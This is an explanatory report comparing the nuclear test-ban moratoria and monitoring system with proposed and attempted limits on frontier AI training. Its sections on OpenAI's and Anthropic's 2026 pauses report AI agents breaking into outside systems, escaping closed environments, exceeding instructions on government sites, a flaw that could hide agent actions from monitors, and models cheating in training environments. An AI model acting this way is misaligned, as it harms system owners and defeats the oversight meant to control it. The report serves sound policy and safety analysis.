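# The nuclear testing moratorium as a model for interim limits on frontier AI training

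## How the nuclear test ban works without being in force

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, so it does not yet bind any state as treaty law. It cannot enter into force until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998. An organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect any further tests.

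Three things restrain nuclear testing even though the test ban treaty is not in force. Most of the world's governments have signed the treaty. Nearly all the countries that used to test have declared a moratorium, a voluntary stop they can end at will. Engineers also built the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. This arrangement matters for artificial intelligence because no binding international agreement limits the training of the most powerful AI systems, and negotiating one could take many years.

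### What a nuclear test is for

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium or plutonium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Designers can calculate how a new warhead should behave and test many of its parts separately, but for most of the nuclear age the surest way to learn whether the whole device worked was to explode one and measure the result. The vast majority of tests were carried out to develop weapons or to study what an explosion does to its surroundings, according to *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, a country-by-country count by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

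A ban on nuclear test explosions removes no warheads from any arsenal, but it counts as arms control because it hinders weapons development. The CTBTO (2026), the test-ban organisation in Vienna, argues that ending tests makes it harder to build a first weapon, upgrade an existing arsenal or develop new, more advanced types. The argument is stronger for advanced designs than for crude ones, because the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design.

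Early nuclear tests took place mostly in the open air. The Arms Control Association counts 528 of these atmospheric tests, which spread radioactive material through the air. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 pushed most testing underground, and the other 1,528 tests in the count were underground. According to the United Nations, an underground explosion emits negligible fallout when fully contained, although some vent to the surface. Even a contained explosion usually shakes the ground enough to be detected.

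### What the treaty bans

Article I of the test ban treaty bars each party from carrying out nuclear weapon tests or "any other nuclear explosion", and requires it to prevent anyone else from doing so in territory under its control (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). A party also may not cause, encourage or take part in a nuclear explosion carried out by anyone else. The phrase "any other" extends the ban to civilian explosions, such as those Soviet and American engineers once set off for digging and mining projects.

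Article I of the treaty sets no minimum size for the explosions it bans. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all interpret the ban as covering any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. The permitted yield is therefore zero, but experiments that stop short of such a reaction, called subcritical experiments, remain lawful. Compliance is hard to verify from a distance. Kimball concedes that very small explosions at the old test sites might go undetected, and the United States has recently accused Russia and China of carrying out such tests.

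The CTBT bans only nuclear explosions, so a state may keep its warheads, build more of them and practise delivering them. In August 2026 Russia announced the training launch of a nuclear-capable intercontinental missile, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then appealed to nuclear-armed states to continue their pauses in testing (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). The launch involved no nuclear explosion, so the treaty would not have prohibited it even if it had been in force.

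### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state joins a treaty like the CTBT by signing it and then ratifying it. Signing is the state's first formal acceptance of the text. It does not commit the state to the treaty's full terms, although under general treaty law a signatory should not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. By ratifying, the state consents to be bound, and each state does this through its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, ratification requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which voted the CTBT down in 1999. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force.

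The CTBT enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so a single holdout among them keeps it from binding anyone. These states all took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Many other treaties need only a set number of ratifications, from any states.

As of early October 2026, 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it. Tonga was the latest to do either, on 7 July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Lists from earlier in the year show 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. Russia's foreign ministry gave the current totals on 24 September, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, in a statement reported in Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*.

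Of the 44 Annex 2 states, 35 have ratified. The nine others fall into two groups:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

Unlike the other five signatories in the first group, Russia once ratified the treaty. It did so in June 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying this restored its legal balance with the United States. It remains a signatory, and its foreign ministry still describes Russia as a participant with all the resulting rights and duties.

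The high totals can overstate progress. The treaty register in the Dutch government's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records ratifications by the Solomon Islands, Sri Lanka, Papua New Guinea and Tonga since the start of 2023. None of them is among the 44 Annex 2 states, whose ratifications are required for entry into force. The only change among those 44 in that period was Russia's withdrawal of its ratification. The last Annex 2 state to ratify was Indonesia, in 2012.

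### The national moratoria

Nuclear testing had almost stopped before negotiations on the CTBT began in 1994. Five countries carried out a total of 47 tests in 1987, while China carried out the only test in 1993.

| State | Tests | Last test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 23 September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | 24 October 1990 | Signed; ratified 2000, withdrawn 2023 |
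| United Kingdom | 45 | 26 November 1991 | Ratified 1998 |
| France | 210 | 27 January 1996 | Ratified 1998 |
| China | 45 | 29 July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 3 | 13 May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 30 May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 6 | 3 September 2017 | Not signed |

The test counts and dates come from the Arms Control Association, which leaves out a suspected explosion over the South Atlantic in 1979. Independent experts have attributed it to Israel, but no government has confirmed that it was a test.

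The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a moratorium on nuclear testing in October 1991, about a year after the last Soviet test. Russia's foreign ministry dates the moratorium from 1990, the year of that test. President George H. W. Bush signed an American moratorium into law in October 1992, and his successor, Bill Clinton, extended it until the treaty was ready to sign. Britain had conducted all 24 of its underground tests jointly with the United States, so the American moratorium also stopped British testing.

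The remaining declarations came later. France paused testing in 1992, resumed in 1995, and announced a final end in January 1996, days after its last explosion. China declared a moratorium in July 1996, on the day of its last test. India and Pakistan declared theirs in May and June 1998, shortly after their tests. North Korea announced a halt in April 2018, but its leader, Kim Jong Un, said around the start of 2020 that he no longer felt bound by it. North Korea has not tested since, though it no longer promises not to.

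Since the treaty opened for signature, India has conducted two nuclear tests, Pakistan two and North Korea six. The CTBTO also counts ten in total. The Arms Control Association counts 2,046 tests before the treaty opened. No nuclear explosion is known to have occurred since September 2017. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* reported when this became the longest such period since 1945.

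These figures count several devices that go off together at one site as one test. India's five explosions on two days in May 1998 therefore count as two tests, and the last Soviet test, which consisted of eight charges according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, counts as one. The figures leave out the very small explosions that the United States alleges and Russia and China deny.

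Under a moratorium, a state commits only to what it has announced and can stop whenever it chooses, so the moratorium may not last. Gorbachev declared a Soviet moratorium in 1985, the United States went on testing, and he ended it in February 1987. The Soviet Union conducted ten tests in 1985, none in 1986 and 23 in 1987. Russia's current moratorium is explicitly conditional. President Vladimir Putin said in November 2025 that Russia would respond in kind if the United States or another party to the treaty tested.

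Governments that support the CTBT are careful about this difference. At a conference in September 2025 they called on all states to maintain their moratoria, but added that these lack the treaty's "permanent and legally binding effect". A resolution put to a UN General Assembly committee a month later contains nearly the same words. The common phrase "the global moratorium" is shorthand for separate national decisions. No single document creates it, and no government can be sure that the others will keep to theirs.

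### The monitoring system and the body that runs it

The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 337 stations and laboratories, which monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for traces of an explosion. By July 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of them. The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, and every signatory can get the raw data and the analysis. Within hours of a suspicious event, governments receive an estimate of its location, time, depth and size.

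The treaty provides for a full organisation, with a conference of parties and an executive council, but that organisation cannot exist until the treaty is in force. For now, a Preparatory Commission, called the CTBTO for convenience, operates in Vienna. Its tasks are to win support for the treaty and to have the verification system ready on the day the treaty takes effect. It has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about 130 million dollars a year.

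Some member states are behind on the regular contributions they owe the commission. In August 2026 the European Union complained about unpaid dues and a budget that does not grow, The Brussels Times reported in *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*.

The commission can gather evidence, but it lacks most of the powers the treaty would give it to follow up on that evidence. On-site inspections of suspected explosions can begin only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, states also have no legal duty to share readings from stations on their soil, as Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* points out. They send the data anyway, on what the 2025 conference called "a testing and provisional operational basis".

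Russia kept cooperating with the monitoring system even after it withdrew its ratification of the treaty, and certified the last of its 32 IMS facilities a month later, in December 2023. A plausible explanation is that Russia wants to keep its freedom to test but still values data about other countries, and sharing its own stations is an easy way to stay in the system. The foreign ministry, however, presents the stations simply as proof of good faith.

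### What a state would break by testing

If the United States exploded a device of a few kilotons deep under the Nevada desert, it would violate no test-ban treaty in force. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) The 1963 treaty permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the border. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, permits underground weapon tests of up to 150 kilotons.

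A US nuclear test in Nevada would conflict with the American signature on the CTBT, and other governments would say so. It would also end the US testing moratorium, which the United States is free to do. The monitoring stations would almost certainly detect the explosion, and the data centre would send its time and location to 188 governments. Because the treaty is not in force, no inspector could demand to enter Nevada, and no council would have the authority to rule on the test.

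The same test by other states would raise different objections. France has signed and ratified the CTBT, so it would be going back on both acts, but the treaty would still not bind it. India has not signed the CTBT, so an underground test would breach only its own 1998 declaration. The UN Security Council has ordered North Korea to stop testing, in resolutions that apply whether or not the CTBT ever takes effect.

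Entry into force would mainly strengthen enforcement and make leaving slower and more public. States could demand an inspection, and the parties could suspend an offender's rights, recommend collective measures against it or take the case to the United Nations. A government can now end its testing moratorium without notice. Once the treaty was in force, a party could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", but it would have to give six months' notice and name the events.

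### What the same pattern would mean for AI training

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, or improves one, by adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine how the model responds. The size of a run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. For the models behind most chatbots, a common rule of thumb is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

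where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10,000 chips finish the job in about 17 days, and 1,000 chips need nearly six months. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule bans a run or makes it wait for approval.

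A threshold of this sort is closer to the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 than to the CTBT, because smaller runs stay lawful and everyone has to agree on how to measure a run near the limit. A complete ban on training would be closer to the CTBT's ban on all explosions, but it would also stop a great deal of ordinary work that nobody regards as dangerous.

An interim restraint on training would be a limit that states or developers observe before any binding agreement is in force. A government could declare that it will allow no training run above a certain size on its territory. A group of governments could sign a treaty that sets a threshold and observe that threshold while their parliaments decide on ratification. A frontier developer, meaning a company or state body able to train models at or near the highest current capability, could adopt the limit as its own policy.

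A declaration or treaty signature limiting AI training would carry about as much legal weight as its nuclear counterpart. The declaration would last only as long as its maker wished, and the signature would create a weaker duty than a treaty in force. Governments ran the nuclear test programmes and could stop them themselves, whereas companies carry out most of the largest training runs. A government could therefore keep its promise only if it also restrained the companies under its jurisdiction, through domestic law or other means.

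Early signatures, declared halts and monitoring built in advance have coincided with decades of restraint in nuclear testing. It is less clear how much of that restraint they produced, or how well similar measures could hold back large AI training runs until a binding agreement exists, while companies are still racing to develop the technology.

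## Limits on AI training that have been proposed or tried

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

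No major developer announced such a pause. Within months, Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, which released its first model that November. A laboratory that wanted to comply would also have had to guess the exact limit, because the letter contained no measure of how powerful a system was and OpenAI had not published the amount of computation used to train GPT-4.

Governments soon began to write compute thresholds into their rules, but only to trigger reporting and safety duties, not to limit the size of training runs. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

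Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer while others continued could make the world less safe.

### A draft treaty with limits in FLOP

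Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, have drafted a treaty that does stop training above a fixed size. It sorts training runs by the computation they use:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without a report or approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run to a new international agency before it starts, and the agency may refuse it.
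- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the agency's executive council has made an exception.

A stricter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Developers rely on RL to turn a model that predicts text into one that can write software or carry out long tasks.

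For a run in the middle band, the state hands over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend that period any number of times, although states may appeal against excessive delays. Once training begins, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a halt to that run or to every run of the same kind.

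The executive council can grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some exempted training runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight. A state that discovers an illegal run on its territory must report it and stop it, and the run can resume only if the agency agrees.

These limits are low by current standards. At the speeds assumed in the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the draft would forbid repeating a run that OpenAI finished before the 2023 letter. MIRI's draft would push new training well below the frontier of that time, the level at which the letter's signatories wanted to hold it.

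As under the CTBT, each state must also prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from breaking the limit. The MIRI draft lets the agency's technical staff change the FLOP figures through a set procedure, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The CTBT's limit of zero never needs such updates. No government has signed the draft or opened negotiations on it.

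### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling the chips used for training through a "Compute Pause Button", a system of laws, records and hardware controls that would let authorities temporarily halt training above a chosen size. The system is meant to make a banned training run harder to carry out, since a treaty can forbid the run without doing so.

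The proposal does not set the size of the limit, but it cites two figures from other regulatory proposals: a total of 10²⁵ FLOP for a single training run and a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours. A limit on total FLOP restricts a single run, while a limit on capacity restricts what an owner could do at short notice, even if the chips are currently used for something harmless.

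Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed limit to go out of date, so they would have an expert panel revise it regularly. The panel would track how models perform on a broad set of tests. A new model that matched the previous best with less computation would be a reason to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would not use such tests to decide directly which runs to stop, because a test can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

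The controls themselves would apply at several points between the chip factory and the finished model:

| Where the control applies | Examples |
|---|---|
| In the hardware | Chips with a built-in cap on FLOP, or chips that need a licence to keep working |
| In the records | A global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, a documented chain of owners |
| In the law | Export controls, limits on how many chips factories may produce |

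The paper compares this arrangement to income tax. Legislators define what people owe, employers withhold most of it before paying wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. For AI, governments would set the limit, licences or capped chips would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would review supply chains and computing logs. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that each part fails without the others, since inspectors need a rule to check against and an unenforced rule is easy to ignore.

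The paper concedes that some of the hardware is not ready and that the political will for such a system may not exist. Most of its mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, so its similarity to the draft treaty should not be taken as a sign that two teams reached the same design independently.

### OpenAI's pauses

No government has tried either design. The first large interruptions to frontier training came from the companies themselves in 2026, after their models had broken into other people's computers.

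In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. During the test, the agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains.

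OpenAI kept some of the work on hold for longer because it also had early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, when it judged that new security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

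OpenAI paused its largest training run but continued smaller runs, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would need extra computing equal to about a fifth of that used for the model use being monitored.

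Outsiders had little means of checking the pause. Axios reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it would delay Astra's release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent review of the Hugging Face incident, but the review examined the agents' behaviour, not whether training had stopped. OpenAI wrote only that it intended to involve external organisations in the wider changes. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, describing it in the past tense, so the public could not watch for a breach while it lasted.

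OpenAI stopped training again in September, and news reports gave different reasons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces the decision to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links it to incidents that summer, when OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing those incidents, which may explain why reporters linked them to the pause.

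OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed RL training and the internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the restart came "11 days" after it stopped, which puts the start of the pause at about 20 September, five days before the announcement. OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have believed that the pause was still in force.

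OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it decided for itself when that was. Before restarting, it had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune reported that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

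These defences received some outside scrutiny in a separate exercise. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Neither the newspaper nor The Tribune mentions any outside check that training had stopped in September.

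### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's interruptions followed similar accidents. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, because an outside tester had left a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet. Five days later the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

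Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside tests of hacking ability on unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused RL training in its higher-risk environments for "several weeks". Environments are simulated settings in which the model practises, such as a computer system with a task to complete. By 31 August the tests and most of the RL training had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until there was better software to detect escape attempts.

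Anthropic gave no start or end date for the RL pause and no figure for the share of training it affected, so an outsider could not tell from the post whether the company had kept to it. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review of the incidents with METR. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* points out that METR's review of OpenAI's incident was already public by then.

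In April, Anthropic imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the RL environments it used in production. Its staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and some contained flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. The company flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty and restored them only after repairs. Anthropic did not describe this as a halt in training, but it shows that a developer may slow down for reasons of quality as well as safety.

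OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training to repair the environments where they train and test models, then resumed. None of these pauses limited how capable the next model could be. The nuclear moratoria also began as unilateral decisions, but the governments that declared them stopped testing for years and did not make resuming depend on building a safer test site. These pauses are better evidence that a developer can interrupt frontier training at short notice than that it will give up a more powerful model.

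### Calls to slow down together

The accidents also led people inside the companies to ask for limits that would apply to competitors. Many Anthropic employees and some of the company's senior leaders signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for greater coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic mentioned the letter in its August post and distinguished decisions a company can make alone from an industry-wide slowdown. It wrote that such a slowdown requires coordination between government and industry and should be "legible and verifiable". It wanted a lawful mechanism of that kind as soon as possible.

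On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would first let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The industry would then coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Neither man announced a date for slowing training, though evaluators inside the companies might be able to confirm a future pause.

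On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems smarter than humans. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

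The accord has more signatures from the leading companies than any earlier document on this list, but its reported terms do not cap the size of a training run or require a pause. Under those terms, an external auditor could check whether a company follows its own safety procedures but would have no training limit to check.

In November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump had just told an audience in China that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

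### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, began a formal dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Both governments announced that they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and placed the exchange "in November 2026".

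An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and officials needed to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. It would not restrict the training of the model behind the agent. Within days of the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that it was far ahead of China and would stay there, the Los Angeles Times reported.

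Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In Xinhua's version, which is compatible with Bessent's but much less specific, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

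The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. So neither government could point to an agreed text if the other broke the understanding. It also concerns military use of AI, so even a detailed written version would not limit what either country could train.

It is unclear whether the dialogue also held its promised November session, and neither government appears to have announced results from one. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they still disagree over American export restrictions on advanced AI chips.

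### Which parts of the test-ban arrangement exist for AI

The table compares these proposals and acts with the three parts of the nuclear arrangement. A signed text counts fully only if the states or companies it would bind have signed it. Outside verification means a check on whether training has stopped or stayed within a limit.

| Proposal or act | Signed text | Declared stop | Outside verification |
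|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | By individuals only | None followed | Requested |
| MIRI draft treaty | Unsigned draft | No | Proposed |
| Compute Pause Button | No | No | Proposed |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | No | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | None reported; METR reviewed the incident |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No | 11 days | None reported |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | No | Several weeks, for higher-risk RL environments | None reported; METR review of the incidents planned |
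| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | By individuals only | No | No |
| Amodei's three steps | No | No | Evaluators promised, with no limit to check yet |
| White House accord | Yes, but with no reported limit on training | No | Auditors promised, for companies' controls |
| US–China dialogue | Separate announcements | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | Nothing in writing | No | No |

AI has had only one of the three parts, declared stops, and each stop was brief and covered only part of one company's work. As of late November 2026, no frontier developer was publicly observing a general halt to its largest training runs. No state has signed an agreement that limits training, and no outside body monitors whether developers have stopped.

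Governments also observed moratoria on nuclear testing before the CTBT. But the Soviet and American governments had each finished hundreds of tests before they stopped, while OpenAI and Anthropic paused before finishing their next models.

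## Four views on copying the test ban for AI

Most nuclear-armed states stopped testing first, signed a treaty afterwards and have waited thirty years for it to take effect. People who write about AI policy disagree on whether to follow the same order for large training runs. Some would begin with a moratorium, even an unenforceable one. A second group wants inspectors and binding rules in place before anyone relies on a moratorium. A third expects rival governments to accept only regular communication, and a fourth opposes any limit on training. The groups overlap, and those who drafted the strictest treaty would accept weaker steps on the way to it.

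### Stop first and negotiate afterwards

*Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, a 2024 commentary by Simon Cleobury, makes the general case for moratoria. Cleobury, head of arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, wrote it for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He argued that governments had little prospect of concluding new treaties, but any of them could still declare a moratorium alone. Each could also choose its own wording and so avoid arguments over definitions, although differently worded promises would be weaker and harder to compare.

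Cleobury thinks such a declaration can matter more than its legal status suggests. In his account, most governments treat a political commitment much like a legal one. A moratorium also gets stronger over time, because breaking a long-observed norm does a state more political harm. In the meantime, it puts pressure on other governments to follow and shows that the government declaring it would negotiate in good faith.

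The nuclear record supports the point about age better than the point about negotiations. Cleobury says the moratoria of the five main nuclear powers preceded talks on the CTBT. Most of them did, but France resumed testing during the talks, and China stopped only in the final weeks of the talks.

Moratoria have also failed to produce a treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer make uranium or plutonium for weapons. They hoped to open negotiations on a worldwide ban, but China and Pakistan have neither made the same declaration nor agreed to negotiate. Cleobury calls the overall record mixed and concedes that a state could observe a moratorium while secretly preparing to end it.

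His own suggestions for AI concern weapons, such as a joint promise by the nuclear powers to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear arms. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested a similar sequence for limits on training. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that the United States restrain its own developers first and move to an international arrangement as early as it can.

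The simplest measure on the AI Futures Project's list is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable. The government could require companies to use all their computing to run finished models for outside customers. They would keep earning money but have no computing left for training. The project believes that Washington could order this now with almost no preparation. It regards the ban as a stopgap until auditors can enforce a less blunt rule, such as one that reserves 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving models.

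One worry is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers make part of their progress by training on the output of American models or by stealing American models and methods, so they would have less to copy if the American frontier moved more slowly. Some supporters of this approach estimate that China is about six months behind but would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped.

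Washington could also make its restraint conditional. The AI Futures Project suggests a cap on the risk that companies may take, which the government would tighten if China introduced similar rules and relax if China sped up. Russia's promise to test nuclear weapons only if another power does is conditional in much the same way. The plan would legally bind American companies, but any Chinese restraint would still be a voluntary moratorium.

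Supporters of interim restraint also doubt there will be time for anything else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to enter into force, whereas President Kennedy had thirteen days to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis. A president who suddenly became alarmed about AI would have to act with the tools already available. A rough deal with China, checked by satellites, spies and inspectors, might provide three months, which both governments could use to develop better verification.

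A country without the largest developers might also take the lead. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, urges Britain to do so. He cites its early rules on in vitro fertilisation and its part in negotiating several arms treaties. He also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. A government that moved first would test that offer, but if every developer sets the same condition, none will stop.

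### Agree on verification before relying on a stop

For the researchers at MIRI who drafted the treaty with limits in FLOP, that standoff is a reason to settle the rules for everyone at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why they think voluntary steps fall short. Together with two related works from MIRI, their case rests on four premises:

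1. Nobody can tell in advance how much training will make a model dangerous. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog.
2. One developer who crosses the line endangers everyone. A stop by the cautious alone only buys time: about six months if the United States pauses, and perhaps a couple of years if China joins it, before somebody else catches up.
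3. A dangerous model would be very hard to take back. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The model itself is a set of files that anyone can copy, so a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy.
4. Rivals will not take each other's word. If countries could choose which chips to declare, China would assume that the United States was hiding some, and the United States would assume the same of China.

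If these premises hold, a secret training run could produce a system that nobody can contain, whereas a secret nuclear test would teach a government something about one warhead. A promise kept nearly all the time is therefore not enough. Barnett extends the point to milder measures, arguing that even a state that only slows its own developers risks falling behind. He concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification.

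Some people at the leading companies also want verification, without endorsing MIRI's treaty. According to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a real pause would need several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could check. In July, the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked for tools to confirm a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules, Fortune (2026) reported.

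Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's founder and its president, goes further and claims that a government that grasped the threat would have no incentive to race. That follows only if governments become nearly certain of catastrophe. A government that put the risk at 10% and expected great power from success might still race.

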